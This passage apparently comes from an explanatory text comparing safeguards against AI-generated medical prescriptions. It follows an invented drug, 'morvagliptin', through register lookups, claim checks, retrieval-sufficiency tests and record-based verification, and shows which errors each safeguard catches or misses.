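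They concede that running the checker on the finished prescription is simpler and more reliable than training the model to avoid forbidden pairs. The list of pairs is fixed, so software can catch every listed pair whose names it recognises, while training only makes the model less likely to write one. However, a strict checker also blocks the few classical recipes that contain a forbidden pair.

Neither approach can verify that a formula suits the patient's syndrome, and the checker does not assess whether a dose is safe. The checker also has no list of real formulas, so a made-up decoction of compatible herbs would score a perfect 1. Detecting the fake would require a formula dictionary.

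### One invented prescription, three safeguards

In the earlier example, a doctor asked for a monthly gliptin. The search found three passages about gliptins, but none named a monthly one. The model might then draft "Give morvagliptin 100 mg once a month".

A claim check splits the draft into separate statements, including that morvagliptin is a gliptin and that patients take it once a month. New searches return more passages about real gliptins, none of which mentions morvagliptin. A verifier that treats unsupported statements as false would flag both, while one that looks only for contradictions might flag neither. When correcting the draft, the model could also introduce a new error by replacing the invented name with sitagliptin, a real gliptin, and leaving "once a month" in place.

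A test of whether the retrieved passages are sufficient to answer the question could keep the model from writing the draft, because no passage identifies a monthly gliptin. The system would decline, ideally explaining that its sources list only more frequent doses. If the test wrongly classified three relevant passages as sufficient, the model would still write the draft.

The register has no entry for morvagliptin, so the check withholds the answer, however convincing the rest is. It does not stop the other two drafts in this table.

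| Draft | Name in the register? | Dose correct? | Right for the patient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morvagliptin 100 mg once a month | No | No such drug | No such drug |
| Sitagliptin 100 mg once a month | Yes | No, the usual dose is 100 mg a day | No |
| Sitagliptin 100 mg once a day, for a patient with type 1 diabetes | Yes | Yes, for type 2 diabetes | No |

A claim check can catch the monthly sitagliptin by comparing the dose with the drug's label, if it retrieves the right line and reads it correctly. The error in the third draft is harder to catch because the drug and dose are both standard, so the system must compare them with the patient's diagnosis.

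*VeriFact* (2025) describes a system that makes this kind of comparison by checking generated text about a patient against facts from the patient's health record. Its performance depended most on how many facts it retrieved, and was still improving at 50, the most the researchers' hardware allowed. If the search misses the entry for type 1 diabetes, the sitagliptin prescription could still pass the check.
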